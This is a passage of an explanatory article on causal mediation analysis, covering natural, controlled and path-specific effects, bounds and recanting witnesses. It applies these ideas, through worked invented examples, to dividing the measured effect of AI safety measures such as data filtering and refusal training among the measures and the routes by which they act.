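# Attributing a safety intervention's effect to its components with path-specific and separable effects

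## The question and the concepts it needs

Causal attribution of safety effects means dividing the measured effect of several AI safety measures among the measures themselves and the routes by which they act. It is needed because developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, seldom rely on a single measure. A developer might remove texts about weapons from the training data, then train the model to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, and afterwards find that harmful answers have become much rarer. Comparing the finished model with an untreated one shows the combined effect of both measures, but not how much each contributed or how it did so.

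Combinations like this are common. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), which announced two models that anyone can download, describes how the company filtered out certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects early in training and later taught the models to refuse unsafe prompts. An *intervention package* is a set of measures that a developer applies together and compares with applying none of them. A *component* is a part of an intervention that someone could, at least in principle, switch on or off without changing the other parts.

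The combined effect of the two measures doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, and to only 10 after the developer applies both filtering and later training. Filtering alone might have reduced the 40 to 12, with the later training adding almost nothing, or the later training might have done this with filtering adding almost nothing. Either measure alone might also have reduced the 40 to 10, which would make one of them redundant.

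Developers occasionally test one component alone. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data from which a classifier had removed weapons-related material, and accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline. This result measures the effect of filtering alone, but it does not show how to divide a package's effect among its components, because refusal training may have a smaller effect in a filtered model, and because the test measures what a model can do rather than how many harmful answers it gives.

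### How developers train a language model

Components enter at different points of a long training process, in which each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) document this process in unusual detail, and both groups published their data and intermediate models.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in web text, code and scientific writing. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Since most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, it is the obvious stage for *data filtering*, which means removing chosen kinds of text from the data before training.

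*Midtraining* continues the same training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later tuning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for what follows, so the stages are less distinct than their names suggest.

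In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from a much smaller set of prompts paired with the desired answers. A safety example would be a dangerous request followed by a refusal. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little new ability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it becomes more likely to produce the better kind. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (DPO). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these later stages, describes both as pushing the model towards responses that get higher scores from a person or from a small model that predicts human taste.

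*Reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own attempts and rewards the good ones. The reward can come from human preferences, in which case the stage overlaps with preference tuning, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, so its results depend on the earlier training stages.

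Developers order training stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published stages of several open models. OLMo 2 went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO. The largest K2-Horizon model had reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. The order can make a large difference to the result. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse unsafe requests and requests beyond their knowledge. Safety tuning followed by knowledge tuning produced many safety refusals but substantially damaged general ability and factual correctness. The reverse order preserved both and still produced the refusals. A description of refusal training as a component is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when in the sequence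 the training occurs.

### What an effect is, and of what

A *potential outcome* is the result that a particular case would show under a particular intervention. Write Y(1) for the share of harmful answers a model would give if its developer applied the package, and Y(0) for the share the same model would give if the developer did not. The *effect* on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can compute it directly, because, as Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, put it, one unit cannot receive two levels of the same treatment at once. Averages are easier to get at. The *total effect* of a package is

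total effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0),

or −30 percentage points in the invented example. Each average involves only one condition, so one group of treated cases and another of untreated cases can supply the two halves.

The notation implicitly assumes that "the package" means one thing. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, state this assumption as the absence of multiple versions of the treatment. Filtering easily violates it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed text about AI systems from a training corpus and replaced it with further samples from the remaining text to keep the corpus the same size. Another developer might delete the same documents and train on less text. Both would report the effect of "filtering", but the two effects could differ.

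When the intervention is a change to training, each case, or *unit*, is a training run. A thousand test prompts can measure one model precisely, but they don't show how much the results would vary in another run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). Tice and colleagues had one run per condition, at roughly 20,000 processor-hours each, and their error bars reflect variation across eight ways of wording the prompts. They acknowledge that cost kept them from measuring variation between seeds. Tuning a finished model takes less computation. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports five DPO runs on identical preference pairs, differing only in seed, with intervals calculated from the five results. Those intervals reflect variation between seeds, but not variation from the choice of data or test prompts.

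If the intervention instead acts on a finished model, for instance by altering its internal signals while it answers, the unit is a prompt given to that fixed model. Collecting more units then takes little effort, but the conclusion is about that one model, and extending it to the training recipe requires a further argument.

### Graphs, confounding and identification

A *causal graph* represents variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. A simple graph for the package might be filtering → hazardous knowledge → harmful answers. Here, hazardous knowledge is a *mediator*, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, illustrates a question about mediators with genetic variants that increase both smoking and lung cancer. The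 variants might make people susceptible to cancer directly, or they might act by making people smoke more.

*Confounding* arises when something else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Shpitser illustrates it with a sprinter's gold medal: fast runners win medals, but wearing one doesn't make a runner faster. An AI company with a large safety team may filter more data and also do more of everything else that makes a model safer. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models across companies would then attribute the effects of all the team's work to filtering.

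Comparisons between successive products have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's alignment changes ranged from the make-up of its pretraining data to the grading of its reinforcement learning, and Astra was also the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. The 53% figure is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but we cannot attribute the reduction to the new data, the new grading, or even the safety work as a whole.

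A causal quantity is *identified* when unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. If it is unidentified, several values remain possible however much of that data is collected. Randomisation is the standard way to achieve identification. If a developer draws lots to decide which of twenty otherwise identical training runs get the package, this removes every arrow that could lead into that decision, so the difference between the group averages identifies the total effect.

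The same lottery helps much less with a question about the mediator, because it assigns the package but not each run's level of hazardous knowledge. A run that happened to learn more from all of its data might know more biology and also follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. Runs with more hazardous knowledge would then give more harmful answers even if the knowledge itself had no effect. The lottery rules out confounding between the package and the outcome, but not this confounding between the mediator and the outcome. Some definitions of the effect through a mediator raise a further difficulty because they rely on a cross-world counterfactual, an outcome for which one case would have to be both treated and untreated.

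### Components and pathways

An intervention's effect can be divided among its components or among its pathways, where a *pathway* is a chain of causes by which the intervention reaches the outcome. These two divisions can differ, but people easily confuse them. They may reason that because filtering removes knowledge and preference tuning teaches refusal, the share of the effect due to filtering must be the share due to missing knowledge. A slightly fuller graph shows where this reasoning goes wrong.

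- Filtering → less hazardous knowledge → fewer harmful answers
- Filtering → poorer recognition of harmful requests → fewer refusals → more harmful answers
- Preference tuning → more refusals → fewer harmful answers

Filtering has two pathways here, with opposite effects on safety. The unfavourable one is a hypothesis with some support. Tice and colleagues cite research in which toxic text in the pretraining data helped models to represent harmful output and made them safer. Shpitser notes in general terms that a strong direct effect and an equally strong mediated one can cancel, leaving almost no total effect. If that happened with filtering, the component as a whole would contribute almost nothing, even though one of its pathways, the loss of hazardous knowledge, prevented many harmful answers.

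Components can also share a pathway. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals and later preference tuning both plausibly work through whatever inside the model triggers a refusal. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took the internal direction associated with refusal from models after supervised fine-tuning, then used it to steer models that had been trained further with several methods, including DPO. All but one of the methods appeared to preserve the earlier representation of refusal. This is some evidence for a shared pathway, though a representation can survive a round of training without carrying that round's effect. If the two components do share a pathway, attributing the effect to refusal may correctly identify the pathway but leave open how much each round of training contributed.

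The two questions also require different evidence. A developer can study the question about components experimentally, with training runs that include each component alone, both, and neither. The question about pathways also requires assumptions about the causal graph, unless the components happen to correspond to the pathways. Robins and colleagues build a theory on that possibility, in which one intervenes on parts of the treatment instead of on the mediator. In the standard example, repeated in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), the treatment is a cigarette and its parts are the nicotine and everything else. The effects of setting such parts to different values are called *separable effects*. They are not necessarily effects through a mediator. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that the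 two differ when the treatment also changes another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome.

### What depends on the answer

The most immediate use is deciding which measures to keep and which to strengthen, and the pathway can matter as much as the size of the effect. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an AI company's account of its release policy, concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for a model users can download, because further tuning can remove them. A determined user can therefore undo a safety gain that works through refusal. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences. It adds that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information from a search tool or a retrieved document. Two packages could therefore have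 the same total effect in testing, even though one suits a downloadable model and the other suits a hosted assistant with web access.

Knowing the pathway also helps in judging whether a result will carry over to another developer's pipeline. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that shared most of their pretraining but finished it on different data, with one branch trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. In one comparison, after supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of test prompts and the safety branch 88.2%. After both branches received the same further training, the safety branch had lost far less of its refusal behaviour than the web branch. A developer who stopped measuring after supervised fine-tuning would have judged the two pretraining mixtures interchangeable.

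## Theory: natural direct and indirect effects

Researchers need to define how much of a package's effect runs through a given pathway before they can estimate it. Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago with the direct effect of an exposure, the part that bypasses a mediator. They usually adjusted for the mediator, in effect comparing exposed and unexposed people with the same mediator value. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that this method can give biased answers. Randomising the exposure alone does not solve the problem. Also randomising a second intervention that blocks the mediator's effect helps only if the exposure and the mediator never interact to cause disease. They *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

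The central quantity in the 1992 article was called the pure direct effect. According to Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Pearl later adopted the definition and renamed the quantity the *natural direct effect*. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, also derived general conditions under which natural effects can be identified from data, and most later work starts from those conditions.

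### Fixing the mediator or leaving it alone

The following example uses invented numbers. Let A be 1 if a developer applies a safety package and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the model recognises a request as harmful, and Y is 1 if it gives a harmful answer. Each case is one training run tested with one dangerous request. The package works partly by improving recognition and partly in other ways, for instance by removing knowledge that a harmful answer would need.

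| | Share of requests recognised | Harmful answers when not recognised (M = 0) | Harmful answers when recognised (M = 1) | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No package (A = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Package (A = 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The total effect is 0.14 − 0.48 = −0.34, a fall of 34 percentage points. Suppose also that nothing else influences both recognition and the answer among cases with the same package setting. Then the two middle columns give the rates a developer would see after forcing recognition off or on.

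Write Y(a, m) for the answer when someone sets the package to a and recognition to m. Write M(a) for the recognition that would occur by itself under package setting a, and E for an average over cases. The *controlled direct effect* is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

The controlled direct effect has a separate value for each level of the mediator. With recognition forced off, the package lowers the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 50%, an effect of −0.10. This is the relevant figure if attackers learn to disguise every request. With recognition forced on, the package lowers the rate from 30% to 5%, an effect of −0.25, which matters more to a developer whose separate filter already flags every dangerous request for the model.

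Because of the interaction, subtracting one of these controlled effects from the total effect does not give the indirect effect. Suppose the package left recognition at 40%. Harmful answers would then fall from 48% to 32%, a total effect of −0.16. Subtracting the controlled effect of −0.10 would leave −0.06, but the indirect effect would be zero because the package had not changed recognition.

The *natural direct effect* instead leaves each case's mediator at the value it would have had without the package:

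NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)].

Y(1, M(0)) is a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines the answer the model would give if treated with the recognition it would have if untreated. Pearl illustrates how natural and controlled direct effects differ with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. For one kind of patient, the drug works only in combination with aspirin, and the patient takes aspirin only while on the drug. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero.

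Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding the mediator constant blocks the route through it, but, as Pearl points out, holding variables constant cannot block the direct route. The *natural indirect effect* is instead the change in harmful answers when the package stays at one setting and only the mediator, recognition, moves from M(0) to M(1).

### Two orders of splitting the total

That definition leaves open whether the package should stay on or off while recognition changes. Both choices give an exact split of the total effect. Robins and colleagues write them as follows, using "pure" and "total" to tell the versions apart:

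total effect = pure direct effect, E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)], plus total indirect effect, E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))]

total effect = total direct effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0, M(1))], plus pure indirect effect, E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)]

In the example, the first split uses the average of Y(1, M(0)). Weighting the treated model's harmful-answer rates by the untreated model's recognition rates gives 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. The direct effect is 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16, and the indirect effect is 0.14 − 0.32 = −0.18. By this split, 53% of the package's effect ran through recognition.

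The other split uses the average of Y(0, M(1)), which is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.36. The direct effect is then 0.14 − 0.36 = −0.22 and the indirect effect is 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, so the mediated share is only 35%.

Both calculations are correct. Recognising a request lowers the chance of a harmful answer by 30 points without the package and by 45 points with it. The package also raises recognition by 40 points, and multiplying that 0.40 by the extra 0.15 gives 0.06, the difference between the two splits. This 0.06 arises only because the package both improved recognition and made it more useful. The first split counts it as indirect and the second counts it as direct. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that the two splits agree when treatment and mediator do not interact on the additive scale, and generally disagree otherwise.

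Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Pearl uses it for the pure version, −0.12 here, while Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use it for the total version, −0.18. Two teams could therefore analyse the same data correctly and report natural indirect effects, one 50% larger in magnitude than the other. A developer who reports a mediated share should include its formula, and preferably report both shares.

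### The mediation formula

The figure of 0.32 combines answer rates observed in treated cases with recognition rates observed in untreated ones. This calculation uses the *mediation formula*. The formula's derivation has three lines, where Σₘ is a sum over the mediator's values and P is probability.

1. E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m). This line sorts the cases by what their recognition would have been without the package, then averages over the groups. It holds by the laws of probability alone.
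2. = Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m). *This line needs cross-world independence.* It replaces the average within each group by the average over all cases.
3. = Σₘ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0). This line replaces potential outcomes with observed rates. It needs random assignment of the package, and it needs treated cases to be free of confounding between recognition and the answer.

Subtracting E[Y | A = 0] gives the natural direct effect. After some rearrangement,

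NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]) × P(M = m | A = 0).

Pearl interprets this as a weighted average of the controlled direct effects, with weights taken from the untreated cases. In the example, this average is 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.16, as before.

*Cross-world independence* is the assumption that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). In the example, this means that whether the untreated model would have recognised a request gives no information about how the treated model would answer that request with its recognition set to m. The assumption can fail because of a "recanting witness", a variable that the treatment changes and that influences both mediator and outcome. Andrews and Didelez warn that researchers often check only for such a variable, although the assumption can fail without one.

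An experiment can test line 3. Robins and colleagues describe a trial with four groups, one for each combination of A and M. If the outcomes under assigned values of M differ from those in cases where M took the same value without being assigned, something confounds the mediator and the outcome. No such trial can test line 2, because researchers never observe M(0) and Y(1, m) for the same case. Shpitser notes that studies that randomise both treatment and mediator also rely on the cross-world assumption when they report mediated effects.

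Whether a causal graph justifies line 2, the cross-world independence assumption, depends on how one interprets the graph. Pearl treats each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term for everything else, and assumes that the error terms of different variables are independent. Under this model, line 2 follows from the simple graph in which A affects M and both affect Y. Robins uses a weaker model, which assumes independence only between quantities that could occur together under one setting of the treatment. Under that model, the same graph doesn't imply line 2. Robins and colleagues conclude that calling such a graph "the true causal graph" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the model behind it.

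Cross-world independence is sufficient for the calculation but not necessary, as Andrews and Didelez stress. Pearl, in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, likewise argues that the conditions researchers usually cite are stricter than they need to be. However, Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, reviewed alternative conditions and found that all of them still required some form of independence between the mediator in one world and the outcome in another.

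### Bounds without the assumption

Without line 2, the data still limit the natural direct effect to a range. Write p₀ and p₁ for the shares of untreated cases with M = 0 and M = 1, and y₀ and y₁ for the harmful-answer rates of treated cases with M = 0 and M = 1. For a mediator and an outcome that each take two values, Robins and Richardson derive

max(0, p₀ + y₀ − 1) + max(0, p₁ + y₁ − 1) − E[Y | A = 0] ≤ NDE ≤ min(p₀, y₀) + min(p₁, y₁) − E[Y | A = 0].

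The formula is easier to follow as a count of 100 cases. In 60 of them, the untreated model would fail to recognise the request. If a developer applied the package and forced recognition off in every case, 50 of the 100 would produce harmful answers. Anywhere from 10 to all 50 of these could be among the 60, because only 40 cases lie outside the 60.

In the other 40 cases, the untreated model would recognise the request. If the package were applied and recognition forced on in all 100 cases, 5 would produce harmful answers, and between 0 and 5 of those might be among the 40. Adding the two groups together, we find that Y(1, M(0)) would be harmful in between 10 and 55 of the 100 cases, compared with 48 without the package.

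The natural direct effect therefore lies between 0.10 − 0.48 = −0.38 and 0.55 − 0.48 = +0.07, so it could be negative or positive. Since the total effect is fixed at −0.34, the matching indirect effect lies between −0.41 and +0.04. The data are compatible with better recognition producing the package's whole benefit, and also with better recognition making things slightly worse.

More data would not narrow this range, because the effect is unidentified. Andrews and Didelez caution against treating such bounds as confidence intervals, which reflect chance variation in a limited sample. Robins and colleagues call the bounds sharp, meaning as tight as possible, while *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) calls them valid but potentially not sharp. In the constructed example, both ends of the range are attainable because the remaining assumptions do not limit how the harmful cases overlap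 with the cases that the untreated model would miss.

The width of the bounds depends on how much M(0) varies across cases. If the untreated model never recognised a dangerous request, M(0) would be 0 in every case, and both bounds would equal the controlled direct effect of −0.10. Bounds are therefore most informative when a package introduces an ability that was almost absent before, and least informative when it improves one that was present in some cases and missing in others.

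### The river blindness example

Robins and colleagues use a pair of hypothetical medical studies to argue that cross-world independence can fail outside contrived mathematics, even when researchers have dealt with ordinary confounding.

For a trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness, researchers choose people at random from a poor area with little medical care. A is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people outside it. Inside the trial, researchers randomly assign who takes ivermectin (M). Outside it, people decide for themselves, since local shops already sell the drug. The outcome Y is poor vision nine months later.

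Ivermectin can harm some patients' sight, because the larvae it kills in the eye provoke an excessive immune response. Trial participants can visit a clinic that treats this reaction, but people outside the trial cannot. People also differ in how ready they are to accept medical treatment, which nobody has measured. Outside the trial, this readiness influences who takes ivermectin but does not otherwise affect sight, because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, it cannot influence who takes ivermectin, but it does influence who accepts treatment at the clinic. A fire then destroys the clinic's records, so only A, M and Y remain.

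Within either group, it is fair to compare people who took ivermectin with people who did not. The data therefore identify the controlled direct effects, which are the effects of having the clinic if everyone took ivermectin and if nobody did. The natural direct effect is the effect of having the clinic if people took ivermectin as they would have chosen to outside the trial. That effect depends on whether the people who would choose the drug would also use the clinic. The outside group shows how many people choose the drug, and the trial shows how well people do on average after taking it, but neither shows how many of those who would choose the drug would also use the clinic.

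Robins and colleagues prove this by changing the hidden rates of drug-taking outside the trial. They raise the rate in one readiness group and lower it in the other, keeping the overall rate constant. Every observable frequency stays the same, but the natural direct effect changes. A new trial that assigned both A and M would not reveal any confounding either. An experiment on separable effects, here one that opened the clinic to people outside the trial, could reveal it.

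Andrews and Didelez offer a second case, in which knee replacement affects quality of life partly through walking speed. They imagine a gene that slows people with natural knees and worsens scarring after surgery. The gene affects the mediator only in untreated patients and the outcome only in treated ones, so there is no ordinary confounding within either group.

A safety package could easily have the same structure. Suppose half of the requests in the constructed example use obscure jargon. The untreated model recognises 10% of the jargon requests and 70% of the plain ones, while the treated model recognises 80% of both. The package also filters the training data with a keyword list, which misses documents written in jargon. Unrecognised jargon requests therefore get harmful answers 60% of the time under the package, compared with 40% for unrecognised plain requests. All other rates are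 the same for both kinds of request.

These figures reproduce every number in the table, but the true average of Y(1, M(0)) is now 0.35, so the natural direct effect is −0.13 instead of −0.16, and the indirect share is 62% instead of 53%. The formula gives the wrong answer because the requests that the untreated model tends to miss are also the ones that filtering does least to make safe. A developer who had recorded each request's wording could correct this by applying the formula to jargon and plain requests separately and averaging the results, which Pearl's theorem allows.

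Splitting the effect in the opposite order still works in both examples. Robins and colleagues show that the average of Y(0, M(1)) remains identified in the river blindness studies, and for the jargon requests it is still 0.36. The split into −0.22 and −0.12 is therefore correct in the jargon example, but the split into −0.16 and −0.18 is not.

### The dispute over natural effects

Natural effects still have supporters because they measure what share of an effect passes through a particular pathway, which controlled effects can't do. Robins and colleagues criticize the cross-world assumption but consider it natural to ask what fraction of the benefit of quitting smoking arises without any change in blood pressure. Wu and Wang consider such quantities useful when the scientific question is about attribution, but add that knowing them need not improve a decision that could be made from the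 average outcomes under each treatment.

Pearl argues that natural effects also matter for practical decisions. A drug manufacturer might want to know whether a drug would still work if it were changed to no longer cause headaches. A controlled effect assumes that everybody takes the same dose of aspirin, but real patients would still take different amounts for reasons other than those headaches. A developer could ask the same question about a cheaper safety package that no longer improved recognition. In the original example, the natural direct effect predicts harmful answers in 32% of cases. Shrier (2024), in *Recanting witness and natural direct effects*, argues that the natural direct effect is usually more relevant to clinicians than the controlled one, because they can rarely control every cause of a mediator.

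Naimi and colleagues reject this argument. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancers. One could ask how much of the apparent excess of cancer is due to the extra screening. But no health authority could give each woman not on the therapy the screening she would have had on it, since nobody knows what that would have been. They conclude that natural effects cannot guide policy and that epidemiologists would often do better to estimate controlled effects. They also observe that any detailed account of how to deactivate a causal path, as Pearl suggests, involves adding a new variable to the path and setting its value, which gives a controlled effect in a larger graph.

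A more basic objection is that the cross-world condition can't be tested. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) states that randomisation cannot enforce it and no data can falsify it. Robins and Richardson present the argument that a theory that makes such untestable predictions isn't scientific, but they also give the replies to it. Many experiments that could in principle check a controlled effect are unethical or infeasible. Those that are run rely on their own assumptions, such as that the people in the experiment resemble those in the original data. Natural and controlled effects do differ in how testable they are, but in practice the difference is often one of degree.

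Applied researchers still largely rely on the assumption. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026), for example, adopts it while acknowledging that it is not testable. For readers who doubt it, the article suggests bounds, other target quantities, or sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the answer under violations of various sizes. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds whenever possible. That seems right for safety packages too, because "53% of the effect came from better recognition" is a much weaker finding if the same data are consistent with a direct effect anywhere from −0.38 to +0.07.

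Robins and Richardson also describe what a direct check would require. A researcher would withhold the treatment and record the mediator, return the subject to the state before the experiment, and then apply the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. This is rarely possible with people. It is more feasible with software, because a researcher can run a copy of a trained network from the same starting state and insert internal signals recorded in another run (activation patching). A developer can also repeat a training run from the same random seed with and without the package. Setting the mediator is still hard, because "recognises the request as harmful" describes a model's behaviour, and a researcher would need to know where in the network this recognition occurs to set it to a recorded value without changing anything else.

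## Theory: effects along chosen pathways

Natural effects split a total effect into only two parts, the part that runs through one mediator and everything else, but filtering can act along more than two pathways. Suppose a model uses the same knowledge of a dangerous subject both to answer harmful requests and to recognise them. A developer who filters out that knowledge would want to know how many harmful answers the filtering prevented by making the model less able to answer, and how many it caused by making the model worse at recognising harmful requests.

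These are questions about *path-specific effects*, the effects an intervention has through chosen pathways while the other pathways behave as if nobody had intervened.

### One setting for each pathway

Here A is 1 if the developer filters the data, and K is 1 if the model knows the subject. M and Y still stand for recognising the request and giving a harmful answer. Knowledge comes before recognition, so the graph has two mediators in sequence and four pathways:

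- A → Y, for example because the filtered data make the model less inclined to follow instructions
- A → K → Y, through missing knowledge alone
- A → M → Y, through recognition alone, for example because the deleted documents contained warnings
- A → K → M → Y, through missing knowledge and then poorer recognition

A single nested counterfactual covers all four:

Y(a₁, K(a₂), M(a₃, K(a₄))).

It is easiest to read from the inside. K(a₄) is the knowledge the model would have under filtering setting a₄. M(a₃, K(a₄)) is the recognition it would show with that knowledge, if filtering otherwise acted on recognition at setting a₃. The answer then depends on this recognition, on the knowledge K(a₂), and on the direct setting a₁. Each setting belongs to one pathway, in the order Y, K → Y, M → Y, K → M → Y. With all four at 1 the expression is Y(1), and with all four at 0 it is Y(0). The effect along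 A → K → M → Y, with the other pathways left untreated, is

E[Y(0, K(0), M(0, K(1)))] − E[Y(0)].

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, define path-specific effects for any graph without loops. They rewrite the causal model so that chosen arrows carry the values their starting variables take under treatment, while every other arrow carries the value its starting variable would have had without treatment. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this rewritten model. The natural direct effect is the special case that keeps only the arrow from treatment to outcome, and the natural indirect effect is the one that blocks only that arrow.

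### The recanting witness

The effect along A → K → M → Y requires the same model to judge the request with the knowledge left after filtering, K(1), and write the answer with the knowledge it would have had without filtering, K(0). Avin and colleagues call a variable in K's position a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

A variable W, other than the treatment itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of the following:

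- a chosen route from the treatment to W
- a chosen route from W to the outcome
- an excluded route from W to the outcome

In practice, one looks for a place where a chosen pathway and an excluded one share their first steps and then separate. Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that in their model can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This effect is unidentified because pneumonia affects survival both directly, which is a chosen pathway, and through antibiotics, which is an excluded one. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identified, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

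Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness prevents identification even if researchers can run every possible experiment on the variables in the graph, including experiments that set the witness directly. Experiments identify the effect if there is no recanting witness and no unmeasured variable influences two of the variables in the graph.

The proof constructs two worlds that experiments cannot distinguish. In both, treatment lowers the share of cases with K = 1 from two thirds to one third. In one world, K falls from 1 to 0 in two thirds of cases and rises from 0 to 1 in the remaining third. In the other, K falls in one third of cases and stays the same in the rest. Experiments show only how common each value of K is under each treatment, and those shares are identical in the two worlds. The path-specific effect depends on how the values of K under the two treatments are paired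 within each case. In a version in the paper's appendix, the probability needed to calculate the effect is 1 in one world and 5/6 in the other.

The same thing can happen with filtering. Suppose, in the constructed example, that filtering acts only through knowledge, and that the model knows the subject in 60% of cases without filtering and 20% with it. As before, a case is one training run tested with one request.

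| | Share of requests recognised | Harmful answers when not recognised | Harmful answers when recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the subject | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model does not know it | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A model with knowledge of the subject gives harmful answers to 32% of requests, compared with 12% for a model without it. Filtering therefore lowers the overall rate from 24% to 16%.

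To divide this 8-point fall, we need the rate for a model that answers with its filtered knowledge but recognises requests as well as it would have without filtering. If filtering never adds knowledge, 20 out of 100 cases keep the knowledge, 40 lose it and 40 never had it. The rate for this mixed model is 12.8%. Missing knowledge prevented 11.2 harmful answers per 100 requests, and poorer recognition caused 3.2.

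Now suppose that all 20 cases with knowledge after filtering would have lacked it without filtering. Then 60 cases lose the knowledge, 20 gain it and 20 never have it. Every observable rate is the same as before, but the mixed rate is 16%. Missing knowledge prevented 8 harmful answers on balance, and changes in recognition caused none.

Filtering could add knowledge in a particular case if the text replacing the deleted documents contained it, or if the altered run learned different things. A developer might reasonably rule this out as rare. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects*, a set of teaching notes, points out that natural effects become identifiable if treatment can move a two-valued witness in only one direction. In the constructed example, the same assumption gives the 12.8%. But real knowledge comes in degrees, and the assumption would help much less with a graded measure,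 because knowing that filtering never raises a test score doesn't tell us which unfiltered score goes with which filtered one.

### What can still be recovered

The difficulty arises only when a₂ and a₄ differ. If knowledge has the same setting wherever it appears, its two roles no longer conflict. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, use this to divide the total effect into three parts. For filtering, these are

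- the effect along A → Y
- the effect along A → M → Y, through recognition but not knowledge
- everything that begins with A → K, whether or not it later passes through recognition

With no other confounders, the formula for each average they need is

E[Y(a₁, K(a₂), M(a₃, K(a₂)))] = Σₖ Σₘ E[Y | A = a₁, K = k, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a₃, K = k) × P(K = k | A = a₂).

This extends the mediation formula and requires the same assumptions. There must be no unmeasured confounding between any of the variables, and the cross-world independence assumption must hold for the two mediators together.

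None of the three parts is the whole effect through recognition, which combines A → M → Y with A → K → M → Y. The second pathway shares the arrow A → K with A → K → Y, which that effect excludes. So a developer can learn how much filtering achieved by changing knowledge, including all the consequences for recognition, but not how much it achieved by changing recognition, even with more precise measurements of knowledge.

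This situation is probably common in model training. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) notes that such variables are frequent in epidemiology, particularly when the mediator occurs long after treatment begins. If a developer filters pretraining data and tests recognition after several rounds of tuning, filtering has had plenty of time to change other things that affect both recognition and the answers.

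### Twenty-four ways to divide one effect

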